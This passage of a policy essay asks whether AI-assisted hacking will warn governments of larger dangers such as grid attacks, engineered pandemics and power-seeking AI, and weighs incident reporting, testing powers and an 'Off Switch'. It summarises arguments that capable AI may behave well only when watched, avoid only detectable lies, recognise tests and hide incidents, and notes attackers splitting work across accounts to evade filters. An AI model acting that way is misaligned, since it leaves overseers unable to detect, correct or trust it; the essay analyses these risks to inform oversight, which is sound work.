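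An attacker can also prepare without doing visible harm. The hacker of September 2026 got into about one website in twelve. If power and water companies were equally easy to enter, which probably overstates the attacker's chances, someone who tried 60 of them could expect to get into five. The attacker could stay hidden in all five and then disable them on the same day, and the public would have seen no harm until then. A state preparing for war has reason to wait like this, but a ransomware gang has little.

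The longer an attacker waits, the more chances the companies have to find the intruder. States have also tended to attack single targets first. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and again, briefly, in 2016. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though its link to AI remained unconfirmed. Attacks like these give some warning if governments treat them as rehearsals for larger ones.

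An engineered pandemic would be harder to see coming, because a rise in hacking is little indication of whether someone is building a pathogen. Ortega notes that a cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid within hours and that a new disease could start killing people within weeks. Infections also double, but they do so in days. If they doubled every three days and a catastrophe meant 100 times as many infections as the level that prompted a response, governments would have about 20 days to act, less than Japan needed for its package.

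Survivors of a pandemic might not even see it as a warning about AI. Its origin might stay in dispute, as with Covid-19, because a pathogen designed with AI's help might show no sign of it. The company that ran the model might have the attacker's conversations, but perhaps only if its filters had flagged them. An attacker could also split the work between several accounts or use an open-weight model. Many people would want more AI afterwards, to design vaccines and detect the next outbreak. Governments might also be too busy dealing with the sick to regulate AI companies, which could keep working during the pandemic.

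### Why more capable systems might give fewer warnings

Governments could also have less time than it appears if warnings become rarer as the danger grows. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this argument about AI systems that try to gain power their developers never meant them to have. He expects early warnings because weak systems are likely to try this clumsily and get caught. More capable systems can better predict what people will detect, and they may behave well whenever misbehavior would be caught, whatever their aims. Developers would then see fewer incidents and could wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

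Some fixes could make misbehaviour harder to notice. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Carlsmith adds that the ability to see why power is useful may develop at almost the same time as the ability to avoid getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short or never occur.

Ben Garfinkel, who helped develop the model of attackers and defenders searching for software flaws, was more hopeful in 2020. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he said that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way. Carlsmith replies that some developers will think the risk is small, or accept it for profit or power, which will put pressure on the careful ones. He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists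 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but climate change was still getting worse when he wrote.

The record so far fits Garfinkel's view better on the question of whether people will notice. The AI systems of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2021, and there were more warnings, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused some of its training. But these events don't refute Carlsmith, because he expects open misbehaviour to come before hidden misbehaviour. A fall in reported incidents in 2027 could mean that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at hiding what they did. Outside investigators could help settle which by searching laboratories' records for incidents that staff had missed. If staff were finding fewer incidents but investigators were not, that would suggest the systems were hiding more.

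Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He doesn't claim that warnings usually fail.

Hackers who use AI can also become harder to notice. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, but a spy does best if the victim never finds out. If AI helps spies more than it helps extortionists, a growing share of the harm will go unseen.

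### Whether rules written for hacking would help

Many responses to hacking would do nothing about these dangers. Neither a ban on ransom payments nor new equipment for the cyber police can stop a biological virus. People who still expect hacking to prompt useful action can best argue that some responses, such as reporting systems, testing powers and emergency plans, can also help with other dangers.

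Reports from victims would help most against a coordinated attack. Since October 2026, Japanese infrastructure operators have had to tell the government which products they use in important systems, according to ITmedia's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026). They must also report attacks promptly and send a fuller account within 30 days. If a power company and a water company both reported attacks, officials might recognise the same intruder and warn other operators.

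Under Ortega's proposal, AI developers would also report anything that weakened their argument that a model was safe, even if it hurt nobody. A single system could therefore cover hacking, biological weapons and AI that escapes control. Suppose a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If a non-expert then used the model's guidance to attack an electricity substation, the developer would have to report it. The same procedure would work for a claim about pathogens. Nuclear power already has a similar rule. In 2024 an American operator reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

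Reports of near misses could add a lot of warning time, because they let governments act at a much lower *R*. If harm doubles every four months, lowering *R* to a hundredth of its previous level adds 27 months. Officials would have to act on events that harmed nobody. They did so after the laboratory accidents of 2014, but have rarely done so with hacking.

The proposal has gaps. Developers could avoid having to file reports by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency check the claims before release. He leaves open-weight models to later research. And if a system hides its misbehaviour well enough, as Carlsmith fears, the developer will have nothing to report.

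Powers to test AI models carry over more directly to other dangers. The NSA reviews in the American AI Security Act would cover biological weapons as well as hacking, so anger about hacking could help pass a law that also addresses a deadlier danger. Such tests are better at measuring what a model can do for a criminal than at showing what it would do unsupervised, since a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently.

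Emergency plans depend on someone already having the authority to act. Ortega points out that American aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. An agency with similar powers over AI incidents could bring electricity companies together after an attack on the grid, or help speed up vaccine production after an outbreak. It could use the same contact lists and legal powers in both emergencies, but would need different experts and supplies for each.

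In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means for governments to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They argue that the switch would also help against terrorism, so people who don't share their fear of extinction would have reason to support it. They doubt that defensive technology can contain every danger, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. But their paper is largely a list of about 400 research questions, including what an emergency plan should contain. The closest any government had come to using such a switch by late 2026 was Washington's June order, which worked because Anthropic could switch off its own models.
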